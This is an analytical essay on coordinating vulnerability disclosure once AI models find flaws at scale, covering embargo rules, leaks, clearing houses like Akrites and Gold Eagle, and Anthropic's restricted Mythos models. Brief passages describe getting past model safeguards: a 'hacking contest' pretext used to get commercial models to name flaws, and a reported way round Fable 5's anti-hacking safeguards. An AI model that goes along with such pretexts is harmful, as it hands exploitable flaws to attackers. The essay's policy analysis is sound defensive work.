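The current edition of the CERT Coordination Center's guide, *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, supports part of this argument. It says that a leak becomes more likely with every party added and every extension of the embargo. It also says that coordination gets harder very quickly as groups grow. If everyone deals with everyone else directly, five organisations make ten pairs that have to coordinate, and twenty make 190. Cases with more parties also tend to take longer, even when the flaw is simple. Adding parties therefore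 raises the risk of a leak both because more people know the secret and because they have to keep it for longer.

CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* acknowledges that coordinators sometimes decide not to tell a vendor about a flaw at all if they can't trust it to cooperate. Suppose vendor A has its fix ready and vendor B needs another week. If A waits, its own customers stay exposed unnecessarily, but if A publishes, attackers learn about the flaw while B's customers are still exposed. CERT/CC sees no single right answer, but it has found that it works to remind vendors that there will be future cases, and that those who repeatedly release early tend to be left out of them. The prospect of being left out should restrain a distributor that needs early notice several times a year, but it will do less to restrain a firm that can win a great deal of publicity from one famous flaw.

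The guide still advises coordinators to accept the drawbacks of a larger group when the software will otherwise stay unrepaired. In an older summary of the guide, CERT/CC suggests that disclosure of a flaw in critical infrastructure may need to reach the people who run the affected systems. For a phone app, it may be enough to tell the developer and let automatic updates deliver the fix.

### The rules of two early-notice schemes

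Linux distributors have worked under need-to-know rules for years. Someone who finds a flaw in open-source software can warn many of them at once through linux-distros, a private mailing list whose rules appear in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The rules allow embargoes of up to 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. One day is a reasonable minimum, though in extreme cases a few hours may help. Before posting, the reporter should ask what the members could usefully do in that time.

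A distributor has to meet nine conditions to join. It must serve users outside its own organisation and must have spent at least a year releasing security fixes within ten days of each flaw becoming public, because a slower distributor would waste the early notice. A project that only rebuilds another distribution's packages must explain how early notice would let it release sooner. An existing member, or someone long active on the related public list, must vouch for the applicant, and the discussion of each application is public. These conditions resemble Chainguard's capability manifests, because both connect early notice to what the recipient can do with it. However, anyone can check a distributor's release dates, while only Chainguard sees the manifests.

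Members may use what they learn only to prepare a fix for their own users, apart from a narrow exception for protecting a distribution's most essential servers. They may tell only the colleagues who have to work on the fix, not the rest of their company or their customers, and they may not ship the fix early, even without explaining what it is for. A company with both a Linux distribution and a hosting business therefore can't pass a warning from one to the other. Athena's private builds, which Athena's members can install 30 days before disclosure, would break both the time limit and the ban on early delivery if the same rules applied to them. Gentoo, another distribution, has equally strict embargo terms. Its *Pre Release Disclosure* requires people to test patches on isolated systems and forbids them to deploy a patch or mitigation anywhere during the embargo, unless the announcement specifically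 allows it.

A linux-distros member that leaks something must urgently tell the reporter and the list, investigate how it happened, and report what it will change. Under the list's rules, a flaw generally counts as public once its fix is in a public repository, with occasional exceptions for changes that don't look like security fixes. By that standard, the wolfSSL flaw was probably public two days before the release.

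OpenSSL's developers run their own prenotification scheme. Their *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) accepts that telling more people makes a leak more likely, but it gives almost as much weight to the work involved. Each recipient needs individual attention, and the patch and advisory may change several times as distributors test them, sometimes right up to the release. A project with a few paid staff can't do this for every company that wants advance notice.

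The same update nonetheless allowed the project to give early notice to its premium support customers as well. The developers argued that these companies could help test fixes and that paid staff already had time set aside for them. OpenSSL's current *Security Policy* allows the project to give early notice to operating-system makers, related open-source projects and companies with which it has a commercial relationship. In 2020 the project gave seven days' notice or less, for high and critical flaws. It now usually gives two weeks and includes moderate flaws. It can drop any organisation that leaks, or whose participation turns out to "not add value".

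So even developers who take the risk of leaks seriously have chosen to tell more people, and to tell them earlier, and they let customers pay to be included. A paying customer may be a good tester, but we can't infer from the payment that the customer protects many users. A firm that only filters traffic or manages other people's computers can't join linux-distros, because the first condition of membership is that the member produces an operating system.

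### How an early fix gives the flaw away

The ban on early deployment exists because a fix reveals the flaw it removes to anyone who compares the old and new builds. AI models have made it much easier to get from the changed code to a working attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests almost exactly this. For each of 41 flaws, researchers gave models the patch and a vulnerable build of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and told them to build an exploit. Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing for 21 of the flaws. The next best result was two, from a model with special tooling.

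All 41 flaws were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. But for at least one flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that had not been publicly described and that one of the benchmark's creators had considered and rejected as too complex. An attacker with such a model would need only one leaked copy of an early build.

A network filter can reveal a flaw even if nobody leaks a file. Fastly, which runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites, explains how in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, its response to the leak of the PHP flaws in October 2026. Anyone can send requests to a protected site and see which ones get through. If a request that worked yesterday fails today, an attacker can change it piece by piece until it works again, which shows what the filter is looking for. The attacker can then try the exploit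 on sites that the filter doesn't cover. Fastly accuses another provider, which it doesn't name, of switching on such a filter before disclosure, and says this was essentially the same as publishing the flaw.

Large networks change their rules all the time, so an attacker who doesn't know where to look could easily miss a new filter. Fastly gives no example of someone working out a flaw from a filter. The danger is much greater when a provider announces the new protection, or when rumours of a flaw are already going round, because attackers then know which software to probe. But if attackers are already using the flaw, a filter that stays off until release day protects nobody before then. CERT/CC treats active attacks as a strong reason to disclose earlier.

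Fastly has a stake in this question because it competes with other filtering companies and benefits from early notice. It objects to early action, but its idea of good practice includes providers quietly preparing and testing protections before the embargo ends. Akamai, a rival, similarly defends the embargo lists that give security companies time to prepare, and complains about participants who race to break the news at the expense of every customer not covered by early notice. Both companies want tighter discipline among the organisations that receive early notice, a group that includes companies like them. OpenSSL tried to stop organisations from seeking publicity this way as early as 2014, when, as The Register (2014) reported, its policy barred them from using advance notice as a selling point.

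### Why Anthropic restricted its strongest model

Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it restricted access to the model itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. The company states that its formal safety policy didn't require the restriction.

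Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, were most concerned that the model could turn separate weaknesses into complete attacks, which used to take rare expertise. They worried less about its ability to find flaws. Anthropic said the restriction would last only until it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

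The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), on 9 June Anthropic released to the public Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against using it for hacking. Anthropic gave the version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

This supports giving a few organisations a short head start. It applies only partly to early notice of a vulnerability, because a single finding exposes one program, while a model can search all of them.

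### Whether US officials resisted wider access

Reports that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in spring 2026 are well founded, though the reasons had little to do with leaks. At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that officials objected to Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations, and an anonymous administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg. Lowenkron and Anderson put the number of new organisations at roughly 70 in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. That would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

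The Journal's sources said the main worry was computing power, because the government's own access might suffer if Anthropic served more users. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) includes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding organisations were continuing. Security was also a concern, and a small group of unauthorised users had already gained access to the model. But a shortage of computing power is not a reason to keep a flaw secret from Debian. The opposition also didn't last. On 2 June, less than five weeks later, Anthropic announced about 150 new members, twice as many as in the plan that officials had opposed, after several weeks of work with the government and others.

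Ten days after that, the government went much further and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

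On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 back (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic's commitments in return included looking for security risks and reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for a time, at the government's request.

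These disputes show that officials thought the strongest models were dangerous in the wrong hands, but not that they objected to telling repair firms about particular flaws. The disputes also reveal a weakness of small circles, since whoever controls the list can close it without warning. Defenders outside the United States lost Mythos 5 three days after its launch and waited more than two weeks to get it back.

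### Who a small circle leaves out

A small group of the largest firms can exclude the people who protect most users. OpenSSL's developers point out that many affected sites run a copy supplied by a vendor, usually with an operating system, and that an update from that vendor is the most effective way to protect them. The vendor may be a volunteer project. A hosting company with a few dozen employees may look after more PHP websites than a global bank does. Each organisation between the author of a fix and the owner of a machine also makes timely installation less likely, as the Software Engineering Institute (2017), the home of CERT/CC, found with Android phones. An Android fix might have to pass from a library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and the network operator. If only the first company in such a chain gets early notice, the phone's owner may gain nothing.

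An organisation's size is also a poor guide to how well it will keep a secret, because a large company has more people who might see a confidential message. The linux-distros list subscribes named individuals, each with their own encryption key, and does not accept a company's internal mailing list. A consistent need-to-know rule would also count individuals, so it could admit two Debian volunteers and turn away a corporation with a hundred thousand employees. The objection is therefore a reason not to choose members by size, but it leaves the case for a small circle largely intact.

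Defenders of a small circle can also reply that outsiders don't need to know about a flaw early if they receive a finished fix at release. The linux-distros rules require the reporter to publish enough detail for non-members to repair the flaw too, though exploit code that isn't essential to the explanation can be held back for up to 30 days. Firms that install updates for schools or hospitals would then lose little by being left out, especially if projects announce the date and severity of a security release to everyone about a week ahead, as OpenSSL does. That notice would give attackers some help, but much less than revealing the affected version would.

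Distributors would lose more, unless someone who was told early had already backported the fix to the versions they carry. After the OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed in 2014, Debian's Yves-Alexis Perez wrote in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* that two days' notice was slightly too short for comfort, though the team would probably have managed if the embargo had held. AI tools may have shortened the work since then, but someone still has to test the backported fix on several old releases.

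The case for telling as few organisations as possible is weakest for companies that filter traffic, because they need the details in advance to have a filtering rule ready. The need-to-know principle therefore doesn't exclude them, but it does limit what they may do with early notice. A few named engineers could write and test the rule in private, and the company would switch it on when the fix came out.

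## The case for fixing in public without an embargo

Early notice of a flaw makes sense only if the flaw is still secret, and some open-source maintainers doubt that AI-discovered flaws are. In their view, if someone finds a flaw with a widely available AI model, other people with similar tools, possibly including attackers, have probably found it too. Secrecy would then mostly slow down the people trying to fix it, so they conclude that maintainers should repair the flaw in public at once and that nobody needs privileged notice.

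### The debate on the oss-security list

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to the public open-source security mailing list oss-security. Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw that a language model had found, and to stop working on such flaws under embargo.

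One of Stanley's worries was that AI companies train their models on users' conversations, so if a maintainer asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw, the model might later reveal it to someone else. This turned out to be a fairly weak reason for fixing flaws in public. Colleagues replied that new data takes about six months to reach a model, while Stanley's projects keep a flaw secret for 90 days at most.

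Duplicate reports were a better reason to fix in public without an embargo. Clemens Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote in the same thread that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), was getting duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

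Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, argued from these reports in May that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with public models and finish the patch in public (Bachmeyer, 2026). A maintainer can't know who else has found the same flaw with the same tool and kept quiet. If the other finder is honest, the maintainer gets a duplicate report, but if the finder is an attacker, people get hacked while the maintainer keeps the flaw secret. Embargoes also take time to manage.

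Stanley said private reports took up so much of coordinators' time that they made mistakes, and that some embargoes broke before distributors had had enough warning. If a report is public, the whole community can help, so the fix doesn't have to wait for a few overworked people. Messages to OpenSSL's security inbox also rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

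The main opponent in the thread was ROI AI, a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack. It saw little evidence of duplicates, since nobody had called any of its reports duplicate or invalid. Bachmeyer answered that many projects now discard bad AI reports without replying, so the lack of such replies proves little. ROI AI (2026) also made a stronger objection, that it would not have reported one serious flaw if it had known that OpenStack would make the report public. If many finders feel the same way, a project that refuses embargoes will hear about fewer flaws.

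Stanley didn't abandon embargoes in the end, but resolved to keep reminding colleagues to avoid them unless necessary.

### The Linux kernel's rules on AI-found bugs

The Linux kernel project has gone further and put the argument into its written rules. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, refused to embargo security fixes long before AI could find flaws, because he considered them ordinary bug fixes (Torvalds, 2008). AI added a practical reason in May 2026, when Torvalds complained that duplicate AI reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", in an announcement reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). People on the list spent their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug a month ago. Secrecy made the duplication worse because reporters couldn't see what others had already sent.

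The project rewrote its rules in late November. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) describes what they now require when someone finds a bug with AI assistance:

- The fix and its description go through the ordinary public patch process. The commit message, which accompanies the code change, must leave out the exploit details.
- The report goes privately to the maintainers of the affected code, together with a reproducer (code or steps that trigger the bug) and a reference to the public patch.
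- Someone who is unsure whether a bug is serious enough for private handling should still report it privately.
- A bug needs no private report at all if it is in a file that nobody has changed for more than a year and that has a single maintainer, such as a driver for very old hardware.

The stated reason is that, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. According to the rules, keeping a bug private "would protect nobody" and an embargo would be needless.

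The rewrite also cleared up a contradiction in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, which had said in one place that an AI-assisted report would go to a public list and in another that only the maintainers should receive it. Such a report now stays private, which is more cautious than Torvalds's original proposal to send everything found by ordinary AI tools to public lists.

Fixes posted publicly also get better testing. Several parts of the kernel project run automated tests on patches posted to the public mailing lists, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko reviews them. It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* points out that a fix shared privately misses these checks and then goes to the lists anyway.

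The kernel project still allows embargoes for other bugs. Under the previous rules, a reporter or an affected party could ask the developers to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to leave time for testing and large rollouts. The usual limit is still seven days.

### A few attackers or all of them

There is good evidence that attackers have useful tools. CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes and much other cloud software, reports that its contributors found real flaws with ordinary commercial models and very simple prompts. They asked a model to list the riskiest files in a project, then told it they were in a hacking contest and needed a flaw in each one. Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer who prepared the November rewrite, thinks even small models are enough. Tarreau (2026) wrote on oss-security that an attacker can run one repeatedly until it finds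 something, and that larger models are just faster.

It is less clear how often two people find the same flaw, because maintainers notice duplicates, which waste their time, but nobody complains about a flaw that only one person reports. Tarreau told Torvalds that the rule was "only 99.9% true", because luck and skill in guiding the model matter. But the kernel team had received up to three reports of the same bug within two days, and Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, adds that most reporters wrongly believe they have done something exceptional.

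Even if duplicates are common, a flaw that a few people know about is not public in the ordinary sense. Joshua Peisach made this objection on the kernel's mailing list, conceding that anyone could in theory find the bug but arguing that announcing it brings it to the attention of many people who would never have looked (Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*).

Suppose the maintainers have finished a fix, and distributors need five days to adapt and test it. If the maintainers publish it today, anyone who understands the patch can attack the distributors' users for five days. If they wait five days and the flaw stays secret, only attackers who have found it independently can attack those users during the wait, and the distributors' packages are ready when the fix is published. Attackers who already know about the flaw can use it during those five days in either case, so independent discovery alone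 doesn't make the embargo worse for these users.

The embargo leaves people who install the software directly from the original project exposed for five more days, when they could have been safe today. If the flaw had been published, everyone would also have known which feature to switch off while they waited. An embargo is harder to defend if it lasts longer than distributors need or slows down work on the fix. Bachmeyer's argument is therefore strong against months of secrecy before a fix exists, but much weaker against a delay of a few days in releasing a finished fix.

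### Three hard cases

The argument is weakest for a flaw that only an unreleased model can find. Torvalds's proposal covered "more or less standard AI tools", and Bachmeyer wrote about public models. The kernel's written rule covers any AI assistance, although a reporter with doubts can still write privately. When Anthropic was the only company with Mythos Preview, others were probably less likely to duplicate its hardest findings. But that advantage was temporary. A 90-day embargo on a flaw found on 7 April would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, though with safeguards against hacking. A finder could test how secret a flaw is by running public models on the same code. If one of them finds it, a long embargo is hard to justify, but a few failed attempts don't prove that an attacker would also fail.

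Another difficult case is a fix that has to reach many products at once, as happened with the Linux kernel in May. Hyunwoo Kim had reported Dirty Frag, a flaw that lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. It affected Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Fedora and other distributions, and the embargo was to run until 12 May. On 7 May someone outside the embargo made the flaw public after spotting it in a code change. Kim then published the details before the patches were ready, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Administrators could protect their machines by switching off parts of the kernel, but that also disabled IPsec, which many organisations use to secure their network traffic.

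Both sides can use this example. The embargo failed, as its critics would expect, but when it failed, the distributors' users had no finished patch. That would happen regularly if projects published every fix without warning. The case is also evidence against relying on a discreet commit message, which is part of the kernel's current approach. The outsider said that no AI was involved, so the case isn't evidence of rediscovery by AI. But if a person can recognise a security flaw from the code change alone, attackers with capable models can check every change as it appears.

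Some devices can't be updated for months. If the manufacturer of an industrial controller needs six months to deliver new firmware, a two-week embargo still leaves the device exposed for more than five months after publication. Keeping the flaw secret for the full six months would delay the fix for everyone who could install it immediately, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. Neither policy protects the device, so its owner needs a mitigation, such as a filter or a disconnected port, and early notice helps only if someone uses it to prepare one. The kernel project's exception for old drivers, made on the grounds that hardly anyone still uses them, is also riskier here than elsewhere, because old equipment that nobody updates may still run them.

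### The distributors' reply and a compromise

Distributors reply that a public patch starts a race, which they lose if they have had no time to prepare. They may not even know it has started. Perez (2026) objected on oss-security that Tarreau's practice of removing details from commit messages also hides security fixes from the people who package the software. Debian's team can't study every change in every project, and it misses some security fixes when nobody warns it.

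The number of fixes makes this worse. The kernel is approaching 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities per release, up from roughly 500 in earlier years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. With a new release every nine or ten weeks, that is about 30 a day. Many are minor bugs in obscure drivers, and a distributor has to pick out the few that need an urgent update. Kroah-Hartman replied to Perez that open-source projects will have to report their security fixes to the EU from December 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act, and that distributors can follow those reports. But he also expects a flood of them, so distributors would still have to work out which are urgent.

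Some people want a very short embargo instead. Replying on social media to a claim that all early-disclosure lists leak, zmanion proposed giving Linux distributors one week's notice, or two at most, of a bug with a clear security impact. zmanion argued that if the information leaks, the outcome is no worse than if nobody had told the distributors. That is true only if the fix is ready and the maintainers notice the leak at once, because they can then publish immediately. If they don't notice the leak, attackers can use the flaw for days before the maintainers publish the finished fix.

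The kernel's rules already contain most of this compromise for bugs found without AI. They advise reporters to contact the linux-distros list only after the maintainers have accepted a fix, because the list's 14 days start with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. Applying the same approach to serious AI-found flaws would keep the early work short and give distributors a few days at the end. This would be a reasonable exception to the kernel's current rule, at least for flaws that affect many distributions and that maintainers have no sign attackers are using.

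### What remediation partners would do without early notice

Remediation partners would matter just as much if projects fixed everything in public, but most of them would learn of a flaw when everyone else did. Firms that write patches would lose the least, because they could work with the maintainers in the open. Even the kernel's rules have allowed developers to share secret details with trusted people who help write a fix. Distributors would have to start their backports on release day, and they would depend on projects to label security fixes clearly and list the affected versions. In the earlier example of the PDF library, the later start would leave the insurer exposed for five more days. Athena would have to give up its members' 30-day head start.

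Firms that filter traffic would lose the most, because they could no longer have rules ready on release day. The kernel's experience is a poor guide to how much this matters. An attacker needs an account on the machine to use a flaw like Dirty Frag, and a filter in front of a website does little to stop someone who already has one. But if anyone can reach a flaw by sending a web request, a filter prepared in advance could protect sites whose owners won't install the fix for weeks.

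## The case for a neutral or public clearing house

If some distributors and traffic-filtering firms need early notice, someone has to choose which of them get it, and when. Usually the finder makes that choice, or a company such as Chainguard that collects findings and sells the repairs. Some people accept that remediation partners should get early notice, but want the choice made by a body that sells neither AI models nor fixes. This clearing house would collect reports from many finders, remove duplicates and send each report to those who can act on it. The Linux Foundation and the US government each launched one in the summer of 2026.

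### Who waits when members go first

The main argument for a neutral body is fairness. Suppose two hospitals run the same old version of a library. One belongs to a coalition and installs a repaired build 30 days before disclosure, while the other learns of the flaw on the same day as attackers. The first hospital's early access also puts the second at risk, because attackers could discover the flaw early if they stole a copy of the repaired build.

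Saini, a researcher at the British open-technology organisation OpenUK, describes this arrangement as narrowing access to widen protection. AI companies limit who can use the models that find flaws, and repair companies limit who gets the fixes. Saini thinks the reasoning is "not obviously wrong", since a public patch may now help attackers sooner than it helps users. The drawback is that those who can pay get shared software repaired first, and the original project gets the fix later.

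A company that sells early fixes also has a conflict of interest, because its subscription is worth more the longer everyone else waits. Athena partly avoids this by letting the submitter set the embargo. But the submitter is usually a member that can install the private build, so it too has little reason to keep the embargo short.

In the companies' defence, Red Hat's "upstream-always" policy is to submit every fix developed for Lightwell to the original project for review, and Athena promises to disclose its findings to the original projects. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in August IBM offered Lightwell Network, the catalogue of repaired packages, free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large charities and think tanks. These commitments should stop the repairs from staying private for ever, but they do less to shorten the wait for them. The free offer also leaves out small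 hosting companies and town water utilities, which are probably less able to cope without it than a leading research university.

Saini suggests judging the commitments by two measurements: the time between a member receiving a repaired build and the fix reaching the public code, and the share of findings that end in a fix the original project accepts. No vendor had published either number when Saini wrote, though Athena's 30-day head start gives a rough idea of the first. If the gap were a few days and most findings led to public fixes, it would be hard to call the arrangement unfair, since many old versions would otherwise get no fix.

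### Akrites: one response team for open source

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other projects, announced Akrites on 25 June. Akrites has a shared response team and a common disclosure process, so that a maintainer deals with one partner instead of dozens of companies that have all scanned the same library. Its roughly twenty founding organisations include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Red Hat, Chainguard and JPMorganChase.

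Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, listed Akrites's four stages on the oss-security list as intake, deduplication and validation, repair, and synchronised disclosure. The team's director, Perron (2026), added that Akrites will normally have a patch ready before it discloses anything, but that it will try to involve maintainers earlier and will make exceptions for projects that work differently. If maintainers aren't involved earlier, engineers from several companies could know about a flaw before they do.

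Every report to Akrites starts at the strictest level of the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use to limit sharing, and only the team assigned to the case can see it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. The Akrites founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, accepts the main argument for limiting access to a small group, which is the risk of leaks.

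The same letter includes promises to judge success by how many systems install a patch and to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, said at the launch that fixes should reach real systems before attackers can turn disclosures into exploits. Taken literally, his statement means that some operators would get fixes before the public. A neutral body would then also be choosing who gets fixes first, but it could base that choice on the harm an attack would do, regardless of who had paid.

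Akrites could use the existing linux-distros list, which is involved only at the last stage, for software that Linux distributions carry. Coopersmith hoped Akrites would do this, and Perron replied that it wants to use established processes. Volunteer distributions on the list would then get the same notice as commercial ones. But much software isn't in any distribution and may need a separate process.

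Akrites also intends to act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody maintains. Eli Schwartz of Gentoo had heard that it would take this role whenever a project failed to fix its software "fast enough". Wheeler (2026) replied by citing the announcement, which limits the role to packages with no active maintainer and leaves fixes to other packages on their maintainers' terms. That mostly settles the matter, but someone still has to decide whether a volunteer who hasn't replied for, say, three weeks counts as inactive.

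Akrites sells nothing, but many of its members sell models or repairs. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee at one of three levels, which carry different benefits. If a higher fee ever bought earlier notice, Akrites would have the same fairness problem as the companies. Its seed money comes from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, which Alpha-Omega manages with the Open Source Security Foundation.

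SecurityWeek noted how closely Akrites resembles Athena, and Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both. Individual engineers can also face a conflict of interest. An engineer on loan from a repair company may learn of a flaw that the company's customers would pay to have fixed that week. Under the confidentiality label, the engineer is not allowed to pass it on, but outsiders would find a breach hard to detect.

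By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its technical chief, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. It had a first draft of its tools, built on VINCE, CERT/CC's 2020 case-handling system, and was bringing in members' experts to test the tools' security. Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. Chainguard's September report describes sending its more dangerous flaws through Akrites, which suggests that the team was handling real cases by then. Neither account gives the number of systems patched, which is the measure the founders chose.

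### OSERA: old versions repaired in the open

The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, or OSERA, repairs old versions that the original projects no longer support. FINOS, the Linux Foundation's arm for financial firms, announced it the day after Akrites was announced. Banks tend to run the same old libraries, so sharing the cost of one repair is cheaper than each bank commissioning its own. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot in which the software company Moderne repaired four Java frameworks for five banks, and three banks tested the whole process from repair to installation.

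At first, only members received the pilot's packages. By late November, OSERA was publishing the repaired code for every version it maintains, including Spring Boot 2.7 (a framework for business applications) and three old versions of the logging library Log4j. Anyone can build a package from that code for free. General members pay between $15,000 and $90,000, depending on their size, for finished releases with evidence of what changed. Premier members also help decide what to repair next.

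Of these schemes, OSERA comes closest to meeting the fairness objection, because its fees buy convenience and influence while the code is open to everyone. A small hospital without a programmer who can build the package could have a local service firm do it. Sharing the code openly works because OSERA mostly repairs flaws that are already public. It would also suit the silent fixes in Athena's first disclosures, but not a flaw that is still secret.

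### Gold Eagle: the US government's clearing house

Gold Eagle began with an executive order of 2 June 2026, which directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearing house with other parts of the government. These include CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the order as also including the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Companies take part voluntarily.

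The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on 14 July and announced that it had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities. But a senior official said on the launch call that administrators were still creating a way to distribute the findings without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle was therefore collecting vulnerabilities before it had a finished system for telling partners about them.

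In August CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, as a software capability that takes in AI-assisted reports, validates them and removes duplicates. It works within VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs, and is meant to supplement private efforts (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). On 28 October, more than three months after the launch, Jay Gazlay of CISA said the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI front end to sort them (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*).

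The best argument for a government role is that it could help people whom commercial schemes are likely to miss. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) points out that the government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are attacking. It could use this knowledge to tell developers what to fix first and to help operators of industrial systems that can't install patches. Even Lorenc, whose company runs a private alternative, thinks the government has an important job in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Bob Costello, a former CISA official, expects local governments and other small operators to benefit most.

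Critics doubt that the government needed a new body for this. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said that the private sector was doing well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given the job. Corridor belongs to Athena, so Stamos also has an interest here. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Researchers and maintainers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA, and the Treasury has no such relationships.

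Companies may also hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet, because it is unclear how far the law would protect them. The information-sharing protections that Gold Eagle relies on were authorised only until 30 September 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). At the launch, the senior official warned that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew them.

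### Compulsory reports in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a different approach and makes reporting compulsory, but only for flaws that attackers are already using. It set 11 September 2026 as the date from which manufacturers of software and connected devices must report any such flaw in their products. They report through a single platform to a national computer security response team and to the EU agency ENISA. The Act sets three deadlines:

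- Within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, the manufacturer sends an early warning, which lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
- Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any steps that users can take.
- Within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation, it sends a final report on the severity, the impact and the security update.

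Most AI-found flaws under embargo fall outside this duty because nobody knows of any attacks that use them. If attacks begin during the embargo, manufacturers whose products contain the flaw must start reporting within a day of finding out, whether or not a patch exists.

While the Act was being drafted, security specialists worried that these reports would give public bodies a running list of unfixed flaws. The national team normally passes each report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, so many governments may receive it. The Act limits this risk by letting companies leave exploit code out of early reports and by letting the national team delay passing them on for good security reasons, such as a coordinated disclosure in progress. Some attackers also already know about these flaws, so there is less secrecy to protect and users gain more from a warning. The worry is more justified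 for flaws that nobody is exploiting, which companies may report voluntarily.

### The danger of a central store

The same worry applies to any clearing house. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand separate projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". In November 2026 hackers gained access to some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* also describes a breach of an FBI database of warrants and background checks. Neither incident involved Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE separately, but the breaches make it harder to assume a government store would be safe.

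One reply is that Athena is already such a store, so rejecting a public clearing house wouldn't remove the target. Spreading the findings over several stores limits what a thief can take from any one. But if finders report the same flaw to Athena, Akrites and Gold Eagle, the thief can steal it from whichever is least secure. A neutral clearing house therefore makes theft less likely only if it replaces some of the other stores, and Lorenc doubts that many finders will go to the government first.

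The number of flaws a thief could steal from a clearing house also depends on how quickly it works. On average, the number it holds equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one stays. If 100 arrive every day, a thief would find 6,000 if each stays for 60 days, but 500 if each stays for five. Having too few staff would therefore make a theft more damaging, as well as slowing the clearing house's work.

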